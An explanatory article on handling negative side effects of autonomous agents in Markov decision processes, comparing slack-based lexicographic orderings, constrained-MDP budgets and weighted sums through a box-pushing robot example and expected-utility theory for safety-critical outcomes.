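# Soft constraints for negative side effects in Markov decision processes

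## Background: side effects, decision processes and constraints

A negative side effect is an undesired effect of an agent's actions that the agent's model of its task leaves out. Robots and other automated planners cause such effects because they optimise one stated objective, which covers only part of their surroundings. If the damage is tolerable, a designer can quantify it and have the agent keep it low without giving up too much of the task. The usual mathematical framework is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. Designers express the aim of limiting damage in the MDP as a soft constraint, a preference that influences the agent's behaviour but can be outweighed by other goals.

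Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, illustrate the problem with a robot that must push a box from one place to another as quickly as possible. The robot's model includes everything that affects the time taken, namely the positions of the robot and the box and the effect and duration of each movement. A rug lies between the two places, but the model doesn't include what pushing a box across it does to the rug. The robot takes the shortest route, across the rug, and dirties it, although its performance is perfect when judged by time alone. An earlier conference paper on the same problem, *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020), adds that the owner may prefer a dirty rug if going around it takes ten times as long.

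### Why task models leave things out

A designer can easily handle a single rug by adding it to the model and penalizing the robot for crossing it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) explained in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* why this approach is limited. Their robot also moves a box across a room, with a vase of water in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can subtract reward for knocking it over. But the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage walls, and it may not be feasible to list everything it could disrupt.

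A reward that depends only on the box has the same total whether or not the vase breaks. Omitting the vase from the reward therefore gives it zero weight in the agent's decision, and if breaking it saves the robot half a second, the optimal behaviour is to break it. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, because people's surroundings already reflect their preferences and a disturbance is more likely to make them worse than better. This presumption has exceptions. Klassen and McIlraith, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Preliminary Report)*, point out that whether a change counts as negative often depends on whom it affects. In their example, a robot truck leaves oil on every cell it crosses. The truck reaches its factory, but a beaver can no longer get to its tree.

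Some of the incompleteness comes from two problems that are as old as automated planning and that careful design cannot eliminate. The qualification problem is the difficulty of listing every condition that an action needs in order to work. Klassen and McIlraith recall John McCarthy's example of a car that will not start because there is a potato in the tailpipe. The ramification problem is the difficulty of listing all of an action's indirect consequences.

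Some side effects appear only after deployment. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020), an overview of the field, collects cases from the press. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, a hazard that emerged only once the machines were used in Asian homes. Users can also disagree about how serious a side effect is. A self-driving car that drives through a puddle at full speed minimizes travel time but splashes nearby pedestrians, and users differ on how much that matters.

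The two accounts disagree about what causes side effects. Amodei and colleagues classify side effects as a problem of wrong objective functions. Saisubramanian and colleagues hold that an agent with a legitimate objective can also cause them if it lacks knowledge. Their example is self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls standing in the road. The instruction "Do not hit obstacles" was sound, but the cars lacked the information that a bird moves away when a car edges forward. If the task objective is sound and well tested, a designer has reason to leave it unchanged and add what is missing separately, because rewriting the objective may break the part that worked and require more testing.

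### Markov decision processes, with and without constraints

The definition in *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is the standard one. An MDP has five parts,

$$M = \langle S, A, T, R, \gamma \rangle .$$

$S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. $R(s,a)$ is the reward for taking $a$ in $s$ (in some versions it also depends on $s'$), and $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

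In the box-pushing experiments of Saisubramanian and colleagues, a state records the robot's position on a 15-by-15 grid, whether it is pushing the box, and the type of surface under it. The reward penalizes every action by one unit of time, regardless of the surface. A model can also omit the rug from the state. This case is harder because the agent cannot tell the states where damage happens from those where it does not.

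A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of actions, for each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \Pr(a_t = a \mid s_t = s).$$

A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, and a randomised one draws from the probabilities. The value of a policy is the total reward that it yields on average from a given start,

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} R(s_t,a_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s,\ \pi \right].$$

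The factor $\gamma^t$ shrinks a reward that lies $t$ steps ahead. As *Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) puts it in its definition of the MDP, smaller values of $\gamma$ give more emphasis to immediate rewards. With $\gamma = 1$ all steps count equally, which makes sense only if the total stays finite, for example because the task is sure to end. An optimal policy $\pi^*$ attains the highest value there is:

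$$V^{\pi^*}(s) = \max_{\pi} V^{\pi}(s) \quad \text{for every } s.$$

Many authors work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and minimise.

Suppose the robot has only two routes. The direct one takes 10 pushes, three of them over the rug, and the detour takes 14 pushes and avoids the rug. With $\gamma = 1$, the costs are 10 and 14, so the direct route is optimal. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the value in the experiments just mentioned, the costs are about 8.0 and 10.2. The direct route is still optimal, but the gap is narrower, so anyone who states a permitted loss of task performance has to say whether it is discounted.

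The MDP has one objective. A constrained MDP (CMDP) has several, and optimises one expected total while it keeps the others within stated bounds. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, gave the subject a book-length treatment. He considered a single controller with several aims, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, which minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the rest. In general form, with step costs $c_0, c_1, \dots, c_n$ and a start state drawn from a distribution $\mu$,

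$$\min_{\pi} \; C_0^{\pi}(\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i^{\pi}(\mu) \le b_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,n,$$

$$\text{where} \quad C_i^{\pi}(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} c_i(s_t,a_t)\right].$$

*Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models* (2025) uses this cost form. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, uses a reward form instead, where the goal is to maximize one expected reward while keeping the others at or above thresholds. Without constraints, either form reduces to an ordinary MDP. For the robot, $c_0$ would be time and $c_1$ the harm to the rug. The bound $b_1$ is then a side-effect budget that applies to the average over many runs.

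An ordinary discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. A CMDP may have no deterministic optimal policy, and no single policy that is optimal from every starting state, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows with a two-state example. The robot's two routes illustrate both points. Suppose each push over the rug counts 5, so that the direct route has a penalty of 15, and the budget is 7.5. The only deterministic choice within the budget is the detour, which takes 14 pushes. A robot that tosses a fair coin between the routes also meets the budget, and averages 12 pushes. Now suppose that half of all jobs start in a corner from which the shortest route misses the rug. Those jobs use none of the budget, so the robot can cross the rug on all the others. The best behaviour from one starting point therefore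 depends on how often the robot starts elsewhere.

### A formal definition of negative side effects

Saisubramanian and colleagues define a negative side effect as an event whose probability depends on what the agent does and where it does it. Let $\zeta = (s_1,a_1),\dots,(s_n,a_n)$ be a trajectory, a finite record of states and actions, and let $E$ be an environment. When the agent follows $\zeta$ in $E$, the side effect occurs with probability

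$$N(\zeta, E) \in [0,1].$$

The formula must include the environment because the same pushes that ruin a rug leave bare boards undamaged. If there are several types of side effect, each has its own function $N_i$. The definition does not require the agent to have access to any of these functions, and the agent typically has access to none of them when it is first deployed.

A second function, the side-effect penalty $R_{N,\theta}(\zeta,E)$, measures how bad the event is by assigning a number to the trajectory. The parameter $\theta$ represents the user's tolerance, so two owners with the same rug and robot share $N$ but may have quite different penalties. In the box-pushing experiments, the penalty is 10 on a surface where the damage is severe and 5 where it is mild. The penalty is separate from the task reward, so nobody has to decide at this stage how many extra seconds the robot should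 spend to keep a rug clean.

The simplest side effects result immediately from a single action in a single state. Saisubramanian and colleagues call these effects Markovian, and they call the states where they can occur susceptible states. The penalty for a Markovian effect is a function $R_N(s,a)$ of one state and one action, and it adds up along a trajectory just as task reward does. Other effects depend on the whole trajectory. For example, a lawn may recover from one crossing but not from twenty in an afternoon, so no fixed amount of harm can be assigned to each crossing. Standard MDP methods do not directly apply when a trajectory's penalty cannot be written as a sum over its steps.

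A side effect is avoidable in $E$ if some policy completes the task and has $N(\zeta,E)=0$ on every trajectory that it can produce. Otherwise it is unavoidable, as when rug covers the entire floor. Klassen and McIlraith make a similar distinction in deterministic planning between necessary side effects, which occur in every plan that reaches the goal, and discretionary ones. The definition does not depend on cost, so dirtying the rug is avoidable even if the detour takes ten times as long. But if every route carries even a one per cent risk that the robot slips onto the rug, the effect is unavoidable.

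The overview by Saisubramanian and colleagues lists six further properties besides avoidability. The examples below follow theirs, except for the last.

| Property | Range | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Mild to safety-critical | A splashed pedestrian; a car that fails to detect a construction worker's hand signals |
| Reversibility | Reversible or irreversible | Marks on a wall that someone can repaint; a broken vase |
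| Frequency | Rare or common | Dirt from a box, in a home with one rug or with rugs nearly everywhere |
| Stochasticity | Certain or probabilistic | A robot that sometimes slips while pushing and scratches the wall |
| Observability | Full, partial or none | A scratch that the robot's sensors register, although nothing in its model marks scratches as bad |
| Exclusivity | Prevents the task or leaves it possible | A box that jams in a doorway; a box that arrives and leaves dirt behind |

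The method that Saisubramanian and colleagues proposed in 2022 covers only part of this range. It is restricted to side effects that are undesirable but not safety-critical, that always occur when the agent takes certain actions in certain states, and that do not prevent the agent from completing its task. The second condition matters least, because an expected penalty can replace a certain one when side effects are probabilistic, as the 2020 conference paper notes. The first is essential because an agent that puts its task first will accept some harm whenever the task requires it. The overview therefore calls the approach unsuitable for safety-critical side effects, which usually require a new model and extensive evaluation before the system returns to service. It justifies studying milder effects by conjecturing that many side effects are serious enough to need attention but not serious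 enough to justify withdrawing the product. Its example is the puddle, but where the boundary lies in a given application has to be decided separately.

### Soft, hard and lexicographic

Amodei and colleagues suggested that a designer who writes "perform task X" should have added either "subject to common-sense constraints on the environment" or "but avoid side effects to the extent possible". The first reads most naturally as a hard constraint, which must hold whatever the gain on other objectives. The second is a soft constraint. A lexicographic ordering ranks objectives by priority, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter and uses the second only to break ties. Under a strict lexicographic ordering that puts the task first, side effects matter only in choosing among policies that are exactly optimal for the task, so the robot takes the 10-push route across the rug instead of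 the 14-push detour. A relaxed lexicographic ordering lets the task fall short of its optimum by a stated amount, called the slack, and a slack of four pushes allows the detour.

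## Writing the task and its side effects as two objectives

A slack is one way of combining a task with a side-effect penalty. Once the penalty is separate from the task reward, every policy $\pi$ has an expected total task cost $C_0^{\pi}$ and an expected total penalty $C_1^{\pi}$. For the box-pushing robot, the task cost is the number of steps. Lower is better for both totals. Let $C_0^{*}$ and $C_1^{*}$ be the lowest value each total can reach on its own among policies that are certain to complete the task. The designer still has to specify when one pair of totals is better than another.

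With the task first and a slack $\delta \ge 0$, the agent minimises the expected penalty among the policies that lose at most $\delta$ on the task:

$$\min_{\pi} \; C_1^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_0^{\pi} \le C_0^{*} + \delta .$$

*Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs* (Miura, Wray and Zilberstein) gives this definition for any number of ranked costs. Its setting is the stochastic shortest path problem (SSP), an MDP in which the agent incurs costs until it reaches a goal.

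A side-effect budget $b$ reverses the roles. The agent minimises the task cost among the policies whose expected penalty stays within the budget, which makes the problem a CMDP:

$$\min_{\pi} \; C_0^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_1^{\pi} \le b .$$

A weighted sum has no constraint. It merges the two totals into one objective, with a fixed weight $w$:

$$\min_{\pi} \; C_0^{\pi} + w\, C_1^{\pi} .$$

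If the task cost counts steps, $w$ is the number of steps worth spending to avoid one unit of penalty.

A strict lexicographic ordering allows no exchange between the objectives at all. Depending on which objective comes first, the agent solves one of these two problems:

$$\min_{\pi} \; C_1^{\pi} \;\; \text{subject to} \;\; C_0^{\pi} = C_0^{*} \qquad \text{or} \qquad \min_{\pi} \; C_0^{\pi} \;\; \text{subject to} \;\; C_1^{\pi} = C_1^{*} .$$

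The term "soft constraint" can mislead readers new to the slack formulation. The formal constraint, the part after "subject to", applies to the task, and the agent minimises the side effect. The side effect is soft in the sense that the agent reduces it only as far as it can without the task loss exceeding $\delta$. No reduction in damage, however large, justifies a greater loss. In the budget formulation, the formal constraint applies to the side effect, and no gain in speed justifies a penalty above $b$. A budget is therefore a hard constraint on average damage, even if the designer sets it generously.

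### Four routes

Suppose four routes lead to the box's destination. Route A runs straight across the rug, B and C cross part of it, and D avoids it. Each route takes a fixed number of steps, and there is no discounting. The last three columns give the settings for which a deterministic robot takes each route.

| Route | Steps | Penalty | Slack $\delta$ | Budget $b$ | Weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
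| A | 10 | 10 | 0 to under 2 | 10 or more | below 0.4 |
| B | 12 | 5 | 2 to under 4 | 5 to under 10 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| C | 14 | 4 | 4 to under 6 | 4 to under 5 | none |
| D | 16 | 0 | 6 or more | 0 to under 4 | above 0.8 |

With a slack of 2, the robot may take A or B, and B has half the penalty of A. A slack of 4 also allows C, which lowers the penalty by one more unit. But C is the best choice at this slack only if the policy must be deterministic. A robot that takes B on half of its runs and D on the rest also averages 14 steps, and its average penalty is 2.5, compared with 4 for C. A slack of 6 allows D, and more slack doesn't help because the penalty is already zero.

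With a penalty budget of 5, B is the shortest route allowed. With a budget of 4, a deterministic robot has to take C. A robot that can randomise does better by taking B on 80 per cent of its runs and D on the rest. This averages 4 units of penalty and 12.8 steps per run.

The weighted sums for routes A to D are $10 + 10w$, $12 + 5w$, $14 + 4w$ and $16$. The thresholds in the last column are the extra steps needed per unit of penalty avoided. Going from A to B adds 2 steps and removes 5 units of penalty, or 0.4 steps per unit, so B becomes worthwhile when $w$ reaches 0.4. Going from B to D adds 4 steps and removes 5 units, or 0.8 steps per unit. Route C never has the lowest total, because it beats B only if $w$ is above 2 and beats D only if $w$ is below 0.5. At exactly $w = 0.8$, B, D and every mixture of them have a total of 16, so the weighted sum gives no reason to prefer the even mixture.

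Whether C is excluded depends on the other routes as well as on C itself. If D took 24 steps instead of 16, C would have the lowest total for weights between 2 and 2.5. A behaviour that no weight can produce in one building may therefore be possible in another.

If the task has strict priority, the robot takes A, and would do so even if there were an 11-step route that avoided the rug. If avoiding side effects has strict priority, the robot takes D, and would do so even if D took a thousand steps.

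Putting side effects first also makes it important to consider only policies that complete the task. If every route did some damage, an agent that put side effects strictly first and could abandon the task would do best by standing still. The slack formulation rules this out by itself under mild conditions. Miura and colleagues prove that it has an optimal policy that is sure to reach the goal, provided that such a policy exists and that every policy that may fail to reach the goal has an infinite expected task cost. They place no similar condition on the lower-ranked costs, which suits side effects because a robot can spend most of its time in states where it does no damage and incurs no penalty.

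### Two ways to choose a point on one curve

The slack and the budget lead to the same policies because both select a point on the same trade-off curve. Let $f(\tau)$ be the lowest expected penalty that the robot can achieve with an average of at most $\tau$ steps. If the robot may randomise, $f$ falls linearly from 10 at $\tau = 10$ to 5 at $\tau = 12$, then less steeply to 0 at $\tau = 16$, and stays there. A slack of $\delta$ sets $\tau = C_0^{*} + \delta$ and gives the penalty $f(\tau)$, while a budget of $b$ gives the smallest $\tau$ for which $f(\tau) \le b$. A slack of 2 corresponds to a budget of 5, and a slack of 4 to a budget of 2.5.

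The correspondence holds wherever the curve is still falling. Take a policy $\pi$ that solves the slack problem, and use its penalty as the budget, $b = C_1^{\pi}$. Suppose another policy met this budget with a lower task cost than $\pi$. The lowest penalty would then already be $b$ or less at a task cost below the limit $C_0^{*} + \delta$, and the curve would be flat from there to the limit. This contradicts the assumption that the curve is still falling, so $\pi$ also solves the budget problem.

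The two formulations can differ on the flat part of the curve, past a slack of 6. A 20-step route that avoids the rug solves the slack problem with $\delta = 10$ just as well as D does, although it wastes four steps. Saisubramanian and colleagues deal with this by breaking ties in favour of the task. Deterministic policies need the same rule, because their curve is a staircase with a flat part after every drop. With this rule, varying either the slack or the budget yields exactly the routes A, B, C and D.

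The line $C_0 + w\,C_1 = \text{constant}$ first touches the curve at a corner, or along a whole straight segment if the slopes match. C lies above the segment from B to D, so no such line touches C first, and a weighted sum cannot select it.

The designer needs the curve to convert a budget into a slack, or the reverse, but usually doesn't have it before solving the problem. In one of Miura and colleagues' test problems, a vehicle searches a grid for a survivor and carries her to safety, and both time and fuel count. The problem began as a CMDP that limited fuel to half of what the vehicle would burn if it minimised only time, so someone had to compute that optimum before setting the budget. Miura and colleagues recast the problem with time as the first objective, a slack on time, and fuel as the quantity to minimise.

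Any budget that some policy can meet can also be written as $b = C_1^{*} + \varepsilon$ with $\varepsilon \ge 0$, so the budget formulation is a relaxed lexicographic ordering with side effects first and a slack of $\varepsilon$. Setting $\varepsilon = 0$ gives the strict ordering with side effects first, just as $\delta = 0$ gives the strict ordering with the task first. Wray, Tiomkin and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints*, build a general model on this symmetry. They represent each objective as a node in a graph and put a slack, which they also call a budget, on each arrow from a higher objective to a lower one. If the arrows form a chain, the model is a relaxed lexicographic ordering. If several objectives point directly to one last objective, the model is a CMDP.

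The choice between a chain and a fan matters once there are two kinds of side effect, say dirt and noise. In a chain that ranks the task first, dirt second and noise third, the robot reduces noise only as far as the slacks on steps and dirt allow. More slack on the first objective can then make the last one worse, as Miura and colleagues point out. Suppose A is silent and B is very noisy. Raising the slack on steps from 0 to 2 moves the robot from A to B, which halves the dirt. If dirt has no slack of its own, the robot can't return to A to reduce noise. A fan avoids this by giving each bounded objective its own limit, but the limits can conflict. In the four-route example, no policy has both a task loss of at most 2 and a penalty of at most 4, because the lowest average penalty at 12 steps is 5.

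### From strict orderings to slack

Researchers ranked objectives in sequential decisions long before anyone applied the idea to side effects. *Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) traces the approach to Mitten (1974), who used a preference ordering over outcomes in problems of fixed length, and Sobel (1975), who extended it to problems without end. In 1998, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári applied ordered criteria to reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from experience instead of computing it from a known model.

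*Multi-objective decision-theoretic path planning* (Mouaddib, 2004) treated path planning as an MDP whose value function has several dimensions, because a single number often expresses utilities poorly. It considered methods based on preferences between solutions and others based on egalitarian social welfare, an approach from economics that gives priority to whoever is worst off. A later journal article (Mouaddib, 2012) developed the same approach and added experiments. Wray and colleagues, including Mouaddib, describe the 2004 work as using a strict lexicographic ordering.

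Wray and colleagues introduced slack in 2015 because they found strict orderings too rigid. If safety ranks strictly above cost, for example, an agent must refuse a minimal risk even when accepting it would greatly reduce cost. They also let the order of objectives vary by state.

Their example was a car that can drive itself on some roads. The two objectives were driving time and fatigue, which built up when a tired driver had to steer. The planner put time first while the driver was alert and fatigue first once the driver was tired. It allowed a slack of 10 seconds in the expected time to the goal to favour roads where the car could take over. On a map of the streets north of Boston Common, the resulting policy took a more direct route when the driver was alert and a longer one, with the car driving itself, when the driver was tired. Neither objective was a side effect in the sense used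 here, because the designers had written both into the model from the start.

The 2015 paper also proves that the best policy under a lexicographic ordering may be one that no choice of weights produces. The proof only covers a narrow case, with four states, no slack, and an ordering that ranks the first objective higher in two states and the second higher in the other two. The states form two pairs, each with one state of either kind. The best policy requires a weight of exactly one third on the first objective in one pair and two thirds in the other, so no single weight works for both. A robot that always ranks its task above the rug doesn't face this conflict. Without slack, a suitable weight can reproduce the strict result for that robot, as any positive weight below 0.4 does for route A. In the four-route example, a deterministic robot with a slack of 4 takes C, which no weighted sum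 would select.

### The augmented MDP

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *Mitigating the Negative Side Effects of Reasoning with Imperfect Models*, brought this machinery to side effects. The agent starts with an ordinary MDP for its task. After deployment it learns of a second objective that the model lacks, and the designer adds that objective without changing anything else. The result is the augmented MDP,

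$$M = \langle S, A, T, [R_1, R_2], o, \delta \rangle .$$

The states $S$, actions $A$ and transition probabilities $T$ are those of the task model. $R_1$ is the original task reward, and $R_2 = R_N$ is the side-effect penalty. The ordering $o$ ranks the task above reducing side effects in every state, and $\delta \ge 0$ is the slack. *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* uses the same formulation, and the 2022 journal article keeps it with little change.

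Slack is needed because every policy that is optimal for the task may cause the side effect. In the four-route example, only A is optimal for the task and only D avoids the side effect. Increasing the slack widens the set of acceptable task policies until, at $\delta = 6$, it includes D. If no route avoids the side effect, the augmented MDP still has a solution, which is the least damaging policy within the slack.

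The definition rests on two assumptions about the original model. The first is that a policy that is optimal for the task in the model is also optimal for it in the real environment. Otherwise, $C_0^{*}$ would be the wrong baseline for measuring a loss. The second is that side effects correlate with features already included in the model. The augmentation adds a reward but no states, so the penalty can depend only on distinctions that the agent already makes. For example, a robot can learn to avoid rugs if the state includes the type of surface under it, but if the state includes only coordinates, the robot can at best learn where the rug lay when it received the feedback.

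### Testing the case for task first with slack

Saisubramanian and colleagues give several reasons for this formulation. In the settings they consider, the task takes priority over side effects. The two objectives may have different units, such as the time taken to push a box and the cost of cleaning a rug. Methods that merge the objectives into one number need careful tuning and may guarantee nothing about the task. Separate reward functions also ensure that learning about side effects doesn't corrupt the part of the model that describes the task. Some of these reasons favour the slack over a weighted sum, but not over a budget.

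The main difference between the slack formulation and the others is its limit on the task loss. This limit holds for any penalty function, which matters when the agent learns the penalty from feedback and may learn it badly. Suppose three deterministic robots, one with a slack of 2, one with a budget of 5 and one with a weight of 0.5, all choose route B when the penalties are right. If the learned penalties are all ten times too large, the robot with the slack still takes B, while the other two switch to D, which takes four more steps per run. If the penalties are all ten times too small, the robot with the slack still takes B, while the other two switch to A. A uniform error of scale doesn't affect the slack formulation because it never compares the penalty with a number in other units. Errors that change the ranking of the routes do affect it, but the task loss still can't exceed $\delta$.

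The claim that a weighted sum offers no guarantee needs some qualification. Let $\pi_w$ be a policy that minimises the weighted sum and $\pi_0$ one that is optimal for the task alone. Since $\pi_w$ has a total no higher than that of $\pi_0$,

$$C_0^{\pi_w} - C_0^{*} \;\le\; w \left( C_1^{\pi_0} - C_1^{\pi_w} \right).$$

The task loss is thus at most the weight times the penalty avoided. With $w = 0.5$, the robot takes B, avoids 5 units of penalty and loses 2 steps, which is within the limit of 2.5. The designer knows the slack from the start but can't calculate this limit before knowing the penalties. Saisubramanian and colleagues compare their approach with seven earlier approaches to side effects, and count two as multi-objective and none as giving a bounded guarantee for the task.

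The slack formulation guarantees task performance but gives no guarantee about damage. Suppose only A and D exist and A's penalty is 1,000. With a slack of 2, the robot takes A on most runs even if it may randomise, because D is six steps longer. With a budget of 5 it would take D on nearly every run, and with any reasonable weight it would take D on every run. Whether to give the task priority is therefore a decision about the application, which the slack formulation only implements. The same reasoning favours a budget where limiting damage matters more than limiting delay.

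Only the weighted sum requires the designer to convert between units. A designer who adds steps to cleaning costs must decide how many steps a clean rug is worth. With a budget, damage is limited in its own units and the task is still measured in steps. But a budget needs a penalty scale on which a limit is meaningful. "At most one splashed pedestrian in a thousand trips" is clear enough, but if mild damage scores 5 and severe damage scores 10, a limit of 5 is harder to justify to a user than a limit of two extra minutes.

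Saisubramanian and colleagues had to tune the weight when they included a weighted sum for comparison in their experiments. They adapted it from a method by Krakovna and co-authors that subtracts from the task reward $\beta$ times the agent's deviation from a baseline. In the adapted version, the baseline was what would have happened if the agent had done nothing in its current state, and the deviation came from a learned model of side effects. They tried values of $\beta$ between 0.1 and 0.9 and kept 0.8, which gave the best trade-off in training. A designer also has to choose a slack, but can state it as a permitted delay without first trying out several policies.

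A budget leaves the task model intact just as a slack does, because both keep two reward functions. The argument for keeping it intact is mainly directed against redesigning the whole model whenever a side effect is discovered, which the 2020 abstract by Saisubramanian and colleagues calls naive because of the retesting involved. A weighted sum is an intermediate case. The designer can store the two rewards separately and add them only when computing a policy, but the value that the agent then optimises no longer shows how well it does the task. At $w = 0.8$, a total of 16 could mean 12 steps with some damage or 16 steps with none.

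A budget can also be impossible to meet. Without route D, the lowest penalty is 4, so a budget of 3 leaves the robot with no permitted policy, while every slack still permits one. Miura and colleagues count this as an advantage of relaxed orderings when there is no clear limit to impose in advance. It matters in homes and streets, where the designer often can't tell beforehand whether a side effect is avoidable. Saisubramanian and colleagues object on similar grounds to a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which the agent stops work if it finds that side effects are unavoidable. Stopping is probably a fault when the side effect is a dirty rug, but the designer should want it when the side effect is an injury.

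One advantage of the weighted sum is that any method for ordinary MDPs can solve it. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* describes it as the usual choice in low-impact reinforcement learning, which trains agents to limit their effect on their surroundings. The weighted sum also rules out a longer route when the reduction in penalty is too small, given the weights, to justify the extra steps. By contrast, a deterministic robot with a slack of 4 takes two more steps than route B to save a single unit of penalty, because the slack allows it. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method uses up the slack even when the gain is minimal.

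Miura and colleagues relate the choice to what the designer knows beforehand. A weighted sum suits a designer who knows exactly how much of one objective to trade for another, though the weights are hard to set and can lead to unexpected behaviour. A CMDP suits a designer with a definite limit to enforce, and a relaxed ordering suits one who can rank the objectives and say how much loss on the first is acceptable. A designer with none of this information can compute every policy for which no objective can be improved without worsening another, and let the user pick. This is easy with four routes, but with thousands of policies the set may be too large to present.

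## Deciding which effects get a soft constraint and which a hard one

A slack, a weighted sum and a budget above zero can all permit some damage. An owner may accept damage to a rug, but not injury to a person standing in the way of the box. Injuries therefore call for a hard constraint, which a designer can impose in two ways. A prohibition sets the side-effect budget to zero, which rules out every policy that could cause the effect. A strict lexicographic ordering with the effect ranked first keeps only the policies that are least likely to cause it. Both give the same result if some policy avoids the effect entirely. If none does, the prohibition rules out every policy, while the ordering still lets the agent act at the lowest attainable risk.

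### Risks that no gain can offset

Expected utility theory identifies the preferences that need a strict ordering. It starts from lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and from one person's ranking of them. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that such a ranking amounts to maximising the average of a single number, the utility, exactly when it satisfies four axioms. Under completeness, the person can compare any two lotteries. Under transitivity, the comparisons never run in a circle. Under independence, mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. The remaining axiom, continuity, concerns three lotteries with $p \succsim q \succsim r$, where $\succsim$ means "at least as good as". Some mixture of the best and the worst must be exactly as good as the one in between:

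$$\alpha p + (1-\alpha)\, r \sim q \quad \text{for some } \alpha \in [0,1].$$

Continuity makes an exchange rate possible. Let $p$ be a fast delivery that leaves the rug clean, $q$ a slow delivery that also does, and $r$ a fast delivery that dirties it. Suppose the owner is indifferent between $q$ and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of $p$ and a 10 per cent chance of $r$. The owner then regards the delay as one tenth as bad as the dirt. But if $r$ is a fast delivery that kills someone, the owner may prefer the slow delivery at every probability of death above zero. In that case, no gamble between $p$ and $r$ is exactly as good as $q$ to the owner, so continuity fails.

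Hausner worked out in 1954 what remains without continuity. If a ranking satisfies the other three axioms, each outcome has a list of utilities instead of a single one, and the person compares the lists lexicographically. Any preference that satisfies those three axioms but doesn't fit on one scale therefore has a lexicographic form. The theorem leaves the length of the list open. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, give a condition under which two entries are enough. They assume a critically unsafe outcome $o^{\dagger}$ and an axiom that they call Safety First: for all lotteries $p$ and $q$ over safe outcomes, and every $\varepsilon > 0$,

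$$\varepsilon\, o^{\dagger} + (1-\varepsilon)\, p \prec q .$$

In words, the best safe prospect combined with any chance of $o^{\dagger}$ is worse than the worst safe prospect without it. Continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, so the person can still trade delays against dirty rugs. Every lottery then splits into a probability $\alpha$ of avoiding $o^{\dagger}$ and a lottery over safe outcomes. The person prefers the lottery with the higher $\alpha$ and compares the lotteries over safe outcomes only if the probabilities are equal. The utility that represents these preferences is $(0, u(o))$ for a safe outcome $o$ and $(-1, 0)$ for $o^{\dagger}$, so the expected value of its first entry is minus the probability of $o^{\dagger}$.

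In an MDP an outcome is a whole sequence of events, and Shakerinava and colleagues add an axiom of memorylessness, under which past events don't affect preferences about the future. The agent can then compute utilities backwards. If an event $e$ brings reward $r(e)$ and doesn't end the run, and the continuation $\tau$ has utilities $u_1(\tau)$ and $u_2(\tau)$, then

$$u(e \cdot \tau) = \big(u_1(\tau),\; (1+u_1(\tau))\, r(e) + \gamma(e)\, u_2(\tau)\big).$$

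The factor $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the probability that the rest of the run is safe, so reward collected on the way to a disaster does not count. In their example, an agent can take four steps, and leaving certain states carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster. From one starting state, the agent gives up a high reward because the other direction is safer. From another, both directions are equally risky, so it goes towards the reward.

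They also prove that lexicographic MDPs have a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state, an advantage over CMDPs. The proof requires every objective to have a discount factor below 1, but the probability of safety has a factor of 1, so the theorem doesn't cover the two-part utility. Discounting safety would make the theorem apply, but it would also treat a later disaster as less bad than an earlier one.

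Shakerinava and colleagues compare a risk budget, a weighted sum and a lexicographic objective that ranks risk strictly first. In their example, an agent needs a short path to a target with an unsafe region in between, and risk is the length of the path inside that region. The weighted sum produces a short path through the region. The budget produces either that path or one that goes around, depending on the budget's size, and a budget of zero goes around. The lexicographic solution also goes around. It needs no weight and has the lowest risk by construction. The example uses only one weight for the weighted sum, so it doesn't show that every weight would fail. They concede that lexicographic objectives suit only goals that cannot be traded off against each other, and that such goals may be uncommon in practice.

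### Testing the case for soft treatment

People put prices on many kinds of damage. If a rug's owner would pay the cleaning bill to save enough time, a strict ordering misrepresents what the owner wants. This argument is sound wherever someone can state the price, but it is weaker for injuries. Anyone who lets a robot move boxes accepts some tiny risk of injury, so Safety First can hardly be a literal description of how people behave. That doesn't mean anyone knows how much risk the work is worth, or could defend their answer to the person who was hurt.

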